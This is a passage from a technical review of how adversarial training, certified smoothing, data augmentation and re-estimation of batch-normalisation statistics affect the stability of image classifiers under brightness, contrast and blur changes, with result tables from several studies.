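In every comparison, training against pixel attacks alone made the network more sensitive to both brightness and contrast. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, TRADES raised the share of pictures lost to brightness from 3.4% to 14.9% and the share lost to contrast from 1.8% to 8.0%. These are the most relevant worst-case results on whether adversarial training also makes networks stable under brightness and contrast changes, and they are evidence that it does not.

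The contrast result agrees with the benchmarks, although the settings here are much milder. A factor of 0.7 is close to the mildest contrast setting in CIFAR-10-C, and in this test it also darkens the picture as well as reducing its contrast.

The brightness result is more surprising, because the network that Ford and colleagues tested, also trained at 8/255, lost almost no accuracy on the brightened pictures in CIFAR-10-C. Unlike CIFAR-10-C, the worst-case test can darken pictures, adds the same constant to all three colour values, and searches for the most harmful setting for each picture. Hsiung and colleagues don't report accuracy for brightening and darkening separately, so any of these differences could explain the different results.

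Shrinking margins don't explain the brightness result well either, because adding a constant to every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged, apart from clipping. Adversarial training could explain the loss if it made networks depend more on a picture's average brightness relative to their margins. Yin and colleagues' test with noise at the lowest frequencies also suggests this.

Generalised adversarial training can give a network good stability under brightness and contrast changes and some resistance to pixel attacks, though less resistance than ℓ∞ adversarial training gives. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong pixel attacks, the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 scored 38.7%, compared with 49.2% for the network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. On ImageNet, the scores were 20.9% and 28.9%, respectively.

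Searching for the most harmful settings during training also matters. When the researchers instead used random semantic settings, followed by ordinary adversarial training, the better of two fine-tuned WideResNets scored 47.5% under the scheduled semantic attacks, compared with 67.8% for the generalised method.

### Adding pixel noise

Adversarial training looks better once the attack includes pixel noise. When Hsiung and colleagues combined brightness, contrast and an ℓ∞ attack, accuracy was as follows:

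| Training of ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| Generalised | 28.9% | 18.4% |

The standard network's 0% accuracy under the combined attack doesn't show the effect of brightness or contrast, because the pixel attack alone already reduces it to 0%. The effect is easier to see in the adversarially trained network, which scored 53.5% on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step pixel attack and 19.1% with the photometric attacks included. Adding the accuracy losses from the three separate attacks would predict about 36%. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives 18%, close to the actual 16.2%.

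So the attacks reinforce each other, at least on CIFAR-10. By the margin argument, one reason is that a pixel attack of 8/255 on a picture already multiplied by 0.7 is as large, relative to that picture, as an attack of about 11/255 on the original. If the pixel attack comes first, the multiplication shrinks the attack and the picture by the same factor.

Tests of pairs of attacks on ImageNet support this. On the adversarially trained network, 58.2% of attacks succeeded when the contrast attack came before the pixel attack, and 48.8% when it came after. However, the other four semantic attacks also did more harm when they came first, and most of them don't fade the picture. A more general explanation is that the pixel attack is more flexible, so it does more damage when it can adapt to a picture that has already changed. The margin effect may also contribute, because the difference between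 the two orders was largest for contrast, at 9.4 points, compared with 5.7 for brightness.

### Rankings of robust networks

Hsiung and colleagues checked whether the networks that best resist pixel attacks also tend to resist semantic attacks, as they should if one underlying property protected against both. They used the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboard. The rank correlation between robustness under AutoAttack and robustness under their composite attacks was 0.36 with random ordering and 0.38 with scheduled ordering.

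These figures don't support a firm conclusion either way. With only ten networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The top ten also have fairly similar pixel robustness, so small differences can reorder them. The strongest reason for doubt is that the correlation between the two versions of the composite attack was only 0.16. If two versions of the same test rank the networks so differently, neither ranking is reliable, and we would expect a low correlation with AutoAttack even if the underlying properties were closely related.

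The individual results also show no consistent relationship between resisting pixel attacks and resisting brightness changes among adversarially trained networks. Of three such WideResNets, those that resisted AutoAttack better lost more pictures to brightness. On ImageNet, however, the less pixel-robust of two adversarially trained ResNets lost more pictures to brightness, 22.8% compared with 14.6%. The difference between standard and adversarially trained networks is much more consistent than the differences among adversarially trained ones.

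### Proving that no brightness setting does harm

A search can find a harmful setting, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no setting in a stated range will change the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate, which makes it a lower limit on worst-case accuracy.

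Li and colleagues obtain certificates by smoothing over the transformation's own parameter. For brightness, their classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds a different random constant to each, and returns the most common label. The constants follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If an attacker first adds b to every pixel, the total added to each copy follows the same distribution with its centre moved from 0 to b. As long as the two distributions overlap enough, the vote can't change much. If the winning label has a share p of the votes on the original picture, its share on the altered picture is at least

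Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |b|/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label is certain to win if this is more than half, which requires

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

On ImageNet, the researchers used σ = 0.4. If the winning label has 90% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and no brightness change smaller than 0.51 can alter the answer. At b = 0.4, the label still gets at least 61% of the votes. Certifying the whole range from −0.4 to 0.4 requires a vote share above 84%. The researchers estimate the share from 100,000 randomly altered copies of the image and use a lower bound with a 0.1% chance of error.

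The older form of randomised smoothing adds independent noise to every pixel, and its guarantee uses the same formula with the ℓ2 size of the attack in place of |b|. Adding 0.4 to every value of a 224×224 colour picture changes it by about 155 in ℓ2 distance. If the winning class gets 90% of the votes, certifying that change would require noise with a standard deviation of about 120 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the picture. Smoothing over brightness works because the attacker controls only one number, so the random changes need to cover only one dimension.

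### Certificates for contrast and blur

The same idea works for multiplication, because the logarithms of successive factors add up. Combining multiplication with brightness is harder, because if an attacker multiplies a picture by 0.6, random constants added afterwards are 1.67 times as large relative to the picture. Li and colleagues therefore first bound how much this wider spread could reduce the winning label's share.

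Gaussian blur also fits, if one measures it by the square of its width. Blurring a picture with width w₁ and then with width w₂ has the same effect as a single blur of squared width w₁² + w₂². The squared width can't be negative, so the researchers draw random values from an exponential distribution with mean μ, and the guarantee becomes

w² < −μ · ln( 2(1 − p) )

With μ = 10, the value used on ImageNet, certifying every blur up to a width of 6 pixels requires a vote share above 98.6%, compared with the 84% needed for the brightness range. A width of 6 pixels is the strongest Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C.

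They trained a separate classifier for each kind of change and measured its certified accuracy on 500 test pictures:

| Certified range | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Multiplication by 0.6 to 1.4, with brightness ±0.4 | 86.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Gaussian blur, width up to 4 pixels (CIFAR-10) or 6 (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 63.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |

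The standard networks had clean accuracies of 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet. When a search over the same ranges picked the most harmful blur, accuracy fell to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and 8.2% on ImageNet. When it picked the most harmful combination of multiplication and brightness, accuracy fell to 9.6% and 0.0%, respectively.

Making the certified classifiers stable under brightness changes lowered clean accuracy by only about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, while making them stable under strong blur lowered it by 12 and 15. Adversarial training, by contrast, makes networks more stable under blur and, in the worst-case tests, less stable under brightness changes. Since brightness stability can be achieved with so little loss of accuracy, difficulty doesn't explain why adversarial training reduces it. However, the certified classifiers can't be used to determine what pixel-level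 adversarial training contributes, because they were trained with random transformations and some of the ImageNet ones started from networks that already had certified robustness to ℓ2 attacks.

A certificate covers only its stated range. Li and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier for a mixture of changes: blur up to a width of 1 pixel, brightness within ±0.1, multiplication by 0.9 to 1.1, and shifts of up to 5 pixels. Its certified accuracy was 58.2%. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, which lies well outside the brightness and contrast ranges, its accuracy was higher than the standard network's on contrast (49.8% compared with 23.8%) but lower on brightness (71.8% compared with 82.4%). When they widened the brightness range of the ImageNet classifier from ±0.4 to ±0.5, however, certified accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.6%.

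All these guarantees also assume that pixel values can go below 0 and above 1. In real image files, values are clipped to that range, which breaks the rule that successive brightness changes add up. Semantify-NN (Mohapatra et al., 2020) includes clipping. It represents the brightness or contrast change as extra layers in front of the network, so existing tools for verifying pixel robustness can calculate bounds through the whole system.

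Li and colleagues estimate that Semantify-NN could certify at most 74% of MNIST images for brightness changes within ±0.5 and contrast changes within ±5%. Their own method certified 97.6% with contrast changes within ±50%. The size of the gap is uncertain because they derived the 74% from a published average and the two methods certify different transformations.

Defocus blur, the kind of blur in the standard benchmarks, needs another approach. Two defocus blurs in a row don't amount to one larger defocus blur, because averaging over a disk twice gives more weight to the centre. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation in the form

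x′ ≈ H( F₁(θ) + F₂(x) )

where θ is the blur setting and F₁, F₂ and H are parts of the imitating network. Inside this network, the setting enters by addition, much as a brightness constant does. Adding further random noise at that point lets them extend the smoothing guarantee to defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. The guarantee applies directly to the imitation, and carries over to the real blur only if the imitation is accurate enough. For Gaussian blur on CIFAR-10, the method reached a certified accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 63.6% for the earlier method.

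Later gains on photometric changes have been modest. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports 62% certified accuracy for contrast factors between 0.6 and 1.4 combined with brightness shifts within ±0.4, equal to the best competing method in its comparison. Certified accuracy is 20% for a combination of translation, blur, brightness shifts within ±0.1 and contrast factors between 0.95 and 1.05.

*Certified geometric robustness* (2026) verifies networks under geometric transformations rather than changes in brightness or contrast, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) does so for camera movement. The second paper tested a classifier that shows pilots whether a runway is visible and was trained without any robustness method. The paper's method could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of one degree.

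## Interventions: training on the transformations or undoing them

If stability under photometric changes and robustness to pixel attacks are separate properties, researchers should be able to change one without the other. Training on semantic attacks raised both, so that result alone can't show whether they are separate. Other methods either train the network on altered pictures without searching for the worst alteration, or undo the alteration at test time.

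### Training on a single transformation

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, trained a 20-layer ResNet on one CIFAR-10-C corruption at a time and tested it on the same corruption, always at severity 3:

| Corruption | Standard training | Training on the corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 90.4% | 91.6% |
| Contrast | 80.6% | 91.6% |
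| Defocus blur | 83.1% | 91.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 33.4% | 87.6% |

After direct training, the network does equally well on brightness, contrast and blur. A picture at 40% contrast therefore contains nearly all the information needed to classify it, so missing information can't explain the low accuracy of adversarially trained networks on such pictures.

Training on one corruption may not improve accuracy on another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, the June 2026 study that uses "adversarial training" to mean training on fixed distortions, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained transformer on 10,000 pictures with either Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Training on the mildest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 72.5%, and training on the strongest raised it to 75.3%. Neither blur training nor noise training improved accuracy much,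 if at all, on the other corruption. Accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed.

The test used only 1,000 pictures, so chance alone could move an accuracy of 75% by a point or two and hide a small transfer between noise and blur. On CIFAR-10-C, mixing noisy pictures into the training data raised accuracy under defocus blur by 2.7 points.

The researchers also found that, after training on blur, the transformer reached the correct class at an earlier layer for blurred pictures. They then broke its internal values down into features from a large dictionary and compared each picture's features with those of its blurred copy. The features matched about as closely as they had before the extra training. The network seems to have learned to use its existing features better, rather than learning new ones that blur doesn't affect.

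Training on a transformation usually requires a formula for it. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, replaces the formula with a second network, G, which learns from example pictures how a natural change alters an image. The classifier then trains on the changes that G can produce:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; θ) ]

This has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, but δ now controls the learned change, such as how dark the picture becomes, instead of adjusting each pixel separately. A model of variation learned on one dataset can also be used for training on another.

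### AutoAugment and AugMix

Mixed augmentation trains a network on many kinds of altered picture in the hope that it will also handle new kinds. AutoAugment, developed at Google, searches for the combinations of simple operations that most improve clean accuracy. These operations include brightness, contrast and sharpness, so a network trained with AutoAugment may already have seen those changes, and its results on them don't show that it is stable under unfamiliar ones. Yin and colleagues found that AutoAugment did very well on CIFAR-10-C, although it wasn't designed to handle corruptions.

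*AugMix* (2019) describes a method that applies several short random chains of operations to each picture and blends the results. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas one long chain can quickly degrade it. An optional consistency loss, based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, penalises the network for giving different probabilities to differently altered versions of the same picture.

AugMix leaves out AutoAugment's brightness, contrast and sharpness operations to avoid overlap with the benchmarks, but it keeps autocontrast, which stretches a picture's values to fill the whole range. The network therefore still trains on the same picture at different contrasts, although autocontrast only raises contrast and the benchmarks only lower it. Kireev and colleagues mention another resemblance, between JPEG compression's distortions and AugMix's posterise operation, which reduces the number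 of intensity levels.

Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix scored 48.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 39.2% for standard training. AugMix's overlap with the benchmark probably doesn't explain such gains, because AugMix helped slightly more on ImageNet-C̄, a benchmark of corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. In *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), it reduced a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 72.8, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. On ImageNet-C̄, it reduced the error from 79.4 to 74.8.

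The benefit in that comparison is much smaller than the one Benz and colleagues measured, where the error fell from 76.7 to 65.3. The consistency loss might explain the difference. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues found that AugMix scored 52.3% on corrupted pictures without the consistency loss and 59.3% with it.

### Adding adversarial training to AugMix

Kireev and colleagues combined AugMix with a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal features as well as the pixels. They started from LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, which compares the values that the pictures produce at several layers of a neural network. Finding the worst picture within a given LPIPS distance is slow. Their shortcut adds a separate perturbation, δₗ, to the input of each chosen layer gₗ:

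max over δ₁ … δ_L of ℓ( g_L( … g₁(x + δ₁) … + δ_L ), y ), with ‖δₗ‖₂ ≤ εₗ

It drops the requirement that some real picture could produce these internal values, so one gradient step is enough. The table shows average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C:

| Augmentation | No adversarial training | ℓ2 adversarial training | Feature-space adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 74.6% | 83.4% | 84.1% |
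| AugMix | 86.6% | 88.3% | 88.5% |
| AugMix with consistency loss | 88.6% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Kireev and colleagues call these gains cumulative, and feature-space training does still help after AugMix. But the gain shrinks from 9.5 points to 1.9, and to 1.0 with the consistency loss. Part of this drop is unavoidable because AugMix leaves fewer errors to correct, but the share of remaining errors that feature-space training removes also falls, from 37% to 14% and then 9%. So on CIFAR-10-C, the two methods mostly correct the same mistakes. The 1.9-point figure may be slightly too high, since another table in the paper gives AugMix alone 86.9%, which matches its results by severity.

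On ImageNet-100, feature-space training adds 1.3 points by itself and 2.5 points on top of AugMix, so their gains show no sign of overlapping. However, each result comes from a single training run.

The combination has a higher average but may not be more stable under contrast changes. Without AugMix, feature-space training lowers accuracy on the contrast corruption from 76.4% to 62.6%, about the same loss as with ℓ2 training. A loss of that size lowers the average over 15 corruptions by less than one percentage point. The published results for the combinations are averages, so AugMix may have prevented the contrast loss or only offset it with gains on other corruptions.

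### Separate statistics for attacked pictures

AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, uses attacked pictures to improve accuracy on ordinary ones. It depends on how batch normalisation works. For each internal feature with value a, a batch-normalisation layer computes

γ · (a − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned numbers. During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of pictures. At test time, the layer normally uses stored values that it has averaged over training.

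Adversarial images produce different feature values from clean ones, so a shared normalisation layer has statistics that fit neither group well. AdvProp therefore uses separate normalisation layers for the two groups and trains all the other weights on both.

In the CIFAR-10-C tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp avoided nearly all of the fog loss that ℓ2 adversarial training caused and a little over a third of the contrast loss. It gained less on Gaussian noise, scoring 77.0% compared with 83.4% for ℓ2 adversarial training. These results don't isolate the effect of the separate statistics, because AdvProp also trains on clean pictures and uses ℓ∞ attacks, and Kireev and colleagues don't give results by corruption for ordinary ℓ∞ training. AdvProp's average of 82.9% is almost the same as the 82.7% they got with ordinary ℓ∞ training. Mixing clean pictures into ordinary adversarial training,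 without separate layers, didn't raise the average.

Results on ImageNet are more favourable. Xie and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, improved by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 6.5 on ImageNet-C, and that bigger models benefited more. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) repeated the method on a ResNet-50 and found improvements of 0.8 and 6.5 points. By contrast, ordinary adversarial training at the usual radius had lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by about ten points.

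### Re-estimating the statistics at test time

Stored statistics can cause trouble at low contrast even in a network that has learned suitable features. Take a filter that detects edges, so that its output shrinks in proportion to the contrast, c. Suppose its stored mean is 0, its stored σ is 1, γ is 1 and β is −0.5. An edge that gives a = 2 at full contrast produces

2c − 0.5

after normalisation. This is the linear example from the theory section, with β as the constant that the faded evidence has to outweigh. At a contrast of 0.2 the result is −0.1, and the ReLU function that usually comes next turns it into zero, which hides the edge from the rest of the network.

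If the layer instead measures σ on a batch of pictures that all have a contrast of 0.2, it gets 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 cancels the fading and gives 1.5 again. The correction is less exact for filters that also respond to average brightness, because the pictures in the batch have different means. For blur, re-estimating σ can restore the overall strength of a weakened feature, but not the detail that the blur removed.

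Normalisation seems to add to the problem. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), a CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation was 1.3 points more accurate on clean pictures than the same design without it, but 4.4 points less accurate on the contrast corruption.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposed re-estimating the statistics on corrupted pictures, which requires no labels and no change to the weights. Nandy, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation for Adversarially Robust Classifier*, applied the same idea to ResNet-50s with adversarial training on ImageNet. The table compares a standard network with one trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255:

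| Test pictures | Standard, stored | Standard, re-estimated | Adversarial, stored | Adversarial, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.2% | 74.4% | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Brightness | 66.5% | 69.8% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Contrast | 38.8% | 50.9% | 9.1% | 43.0% |
| Fog | 44.1% | 58.3% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| Defocus blur | 39.1% | 36.3% | 23.9% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 31.5% | 42.0% | 24.0% | 55.5% |
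| Average of 15 corruptions | 39.0% | 49.0% | 32.2% | 51.7% |

Re-estimation recovers most of the accuracy that the adversarially trained network had lost on contrast and fog. A second network, trained at an ℓ2 radius of 3, also improved, from 9.6% to 44.0% on contrast and from 6.1% to 42.4% on fog. Re-estimation does not change the weights, so these networks must already have had features that could identify faded pictures. They failed almost completely at low contrast largely because they normalised those features with the wrong statistics.

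Re-estimating the statistics changes the comparison with standard training. With stored statistics, low contrast reduces the ℓ∞ network's accuracy by 54 points from its clean level and the standard network's by 36. With re-estimated statistics, the drops are 18 and 24 points. The ℓ∞ network's drop is then also smaller than the standard network's for brightness, far smaller for defocus blur, and about the same for fog. Adversarial training therefore no longer appears to trade stability under contrast changes for stability under blur. This is the best evidence so far that adversarial training brings some photometric stability as a by-product, and that fixed statistics hide it.

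The evidence from other networks is less favourable. Benz and colleagues re-estimated the statistics from 32 pictures and give these averages for ResNet-50s:

| Benchmark and training | Stored | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, standard | 74.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10-C, ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-C, standard | 39.2% | 48.7% |
| ImageNet-C, ℓ2 adversarial, 3 | 31.1% | 46.9% |
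| ImageNet-C, ℓ∞ adversarial, 8/255 | 23.8% | 38.1% |

Here the adversarially trained networks still do worse than the standard ones after re-estimation, perhaps because 32 pictures give rougher statistics and because 8/255 is a larger radius than Nandy and colleagues used. On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation also helps the standard network more than the adversarially trained ones. Benz and colleagues don't separate contrast from the other corruptions for these networks, so it is unclear whether wrong statistics also explain the contrast loss on CIFAR-10.

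Their other experiments fit the idea that corruptions mainly change the strength of early features. Re-estimating only the first third of an 18-layer ResNet raised its CIFAR-10-C accuracy from 73.9% to 83.1%, nearly as much as re-estimating every layer (84.3%). Re-estimating only the last third gave 73.5%. In a 56-layer ResNet, correcting σ alone gave 81.6%, while correcting μ alone gave 71.7%, barely above the original 70.7%. On ImageNet-C, however, correcting only one of the two made the networks worse.

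Re-estimation can also reduce accuracy. For the small ResNet-20 at severity 3, it left accuracy on contrast at 80.6% and lowered accuracy on brightness from 90.4% to 82.6%. Brightening had done little harm before re-estimation, so the rough statistics from 32 pictures probably did more damage than the mismatch they were meant to correct.

The method needs a batch of pictures with the same corruption. A car driving through fog could collect such a batch, but a website that receives unrelated photographs could not. In Nandy and colleagues' tests on pictures with heavy Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ network scored 0.4% with stored statistics, 11.5% with statistics from 8 pictures, 37.1% with 32 and 44.8% with 512. A system that updates its statistics gradually also lags behind when conditions change, and *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) notes that it takes many consecutive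 batches of the same corruption to catch up.

### Correcting one picture at a time

Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, undo the change in the picture itself, so they don't need a batch. Their method, FoCAL, produces many versions of a picture, for example at different contrasts, and passes the most typical-looking one to an unmodified classifier. It chooses the transformation t that minimises a score, E:

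t* = argmin over t of E(t(x))

One part of the score comes from CLIP and is low when the picture clearly matches some class. The other comes from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and is low when the generator accurately predicts noise added to the picture, which suggests that the picture resembles the generator's training data. Trying every setting would take too long, so new settings are chosen based on earlier scores, and the search usually needs 50 to 100 evaluations.

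The method works because a faded picture and its original lead to the same set of candidates if each change is reversible. If the search finds the candidate with the lowest score, it turns both into the same picture, so the classifier gives both the same answer. Clipping isn't reversible, so it breaks this guarantee. The guarantee covers only consistency, so the classifier can still give both the same wrong answer.

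Singhal and colleagues tested FoCAL with CLIP on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet pictures with altered colour or contrast. FoCAL raised accuracy by 4.1 points on average under contrast changes and by nearly 12 under the largest ones. Under colour shifts, accuracy rose by 9.9 points on average and by nearly 15 for larger shifts. Methods trained specifically to correct lighting still do better. FoCAL is also slow, and the user has to choose which kinds of change it searches over.

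FoCAL is not designed to remove pixel attacks. If someone attacks a faded picture and FoCAL then restores the contrast, it also amplifies the attack, as per-image standardisation does.

### Effects on accuracy under attack

Changing the normalisation statistics is the most direct test of whether robustness to pixel attacks and robustness to low contrast can change separately, because the network's weights stay fixed. With stored statistics, the ℓ∞ network of Nandy and colleagues classified 34.2% of pictures correctly under a pixel attack but only 9.1% at low contrast. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy to 41.1% under attack and 43.0% at low contrast.

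The seven-point gain under attack is less certain. An attacker needs the network's gradients, which now depend on the other pictures in the batch. Nandy and colleagues approximated these gradients by averaging over ten versions of the network with slightly different statistics, so their attack may have been weaker than the one on the original network. Benz and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics on attacked pictures made networks less robust to attack, although they give no figures. Re-estimation also creates a weakness, because anyone who can add pictures to the batch can influence the statistics used for the other pictures.

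Ordinary adversarial training makes classifiers more robust to attack but less stable under contrast changes, at least with stored statistics. Feature-space training does the same, and in tests by Kireev and colleagues it made networks substantially more robust to ℓ2 attacks despite the 14-point loss on contrast. They didn't attack their AugMix or AdvProp networks, so we can't tell from those results whether corruption accuracy improved without a gain in pixel robustness.

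In the worst-case tests, the standard CIFAR-10 network misclassified few pictures under brightness or contrast attacks but all of them under pixel attacks. This is still the clearest example of photometric stability without pixel robustness. Two approaches have produced networks with a useful amount of both: generalised adversarial training, and adversarial training followed by re-estimation. Generalised adversarial training doesn't need a batch of similarly altered pictures, as re-estimation does, but it has to include the transformations in training.
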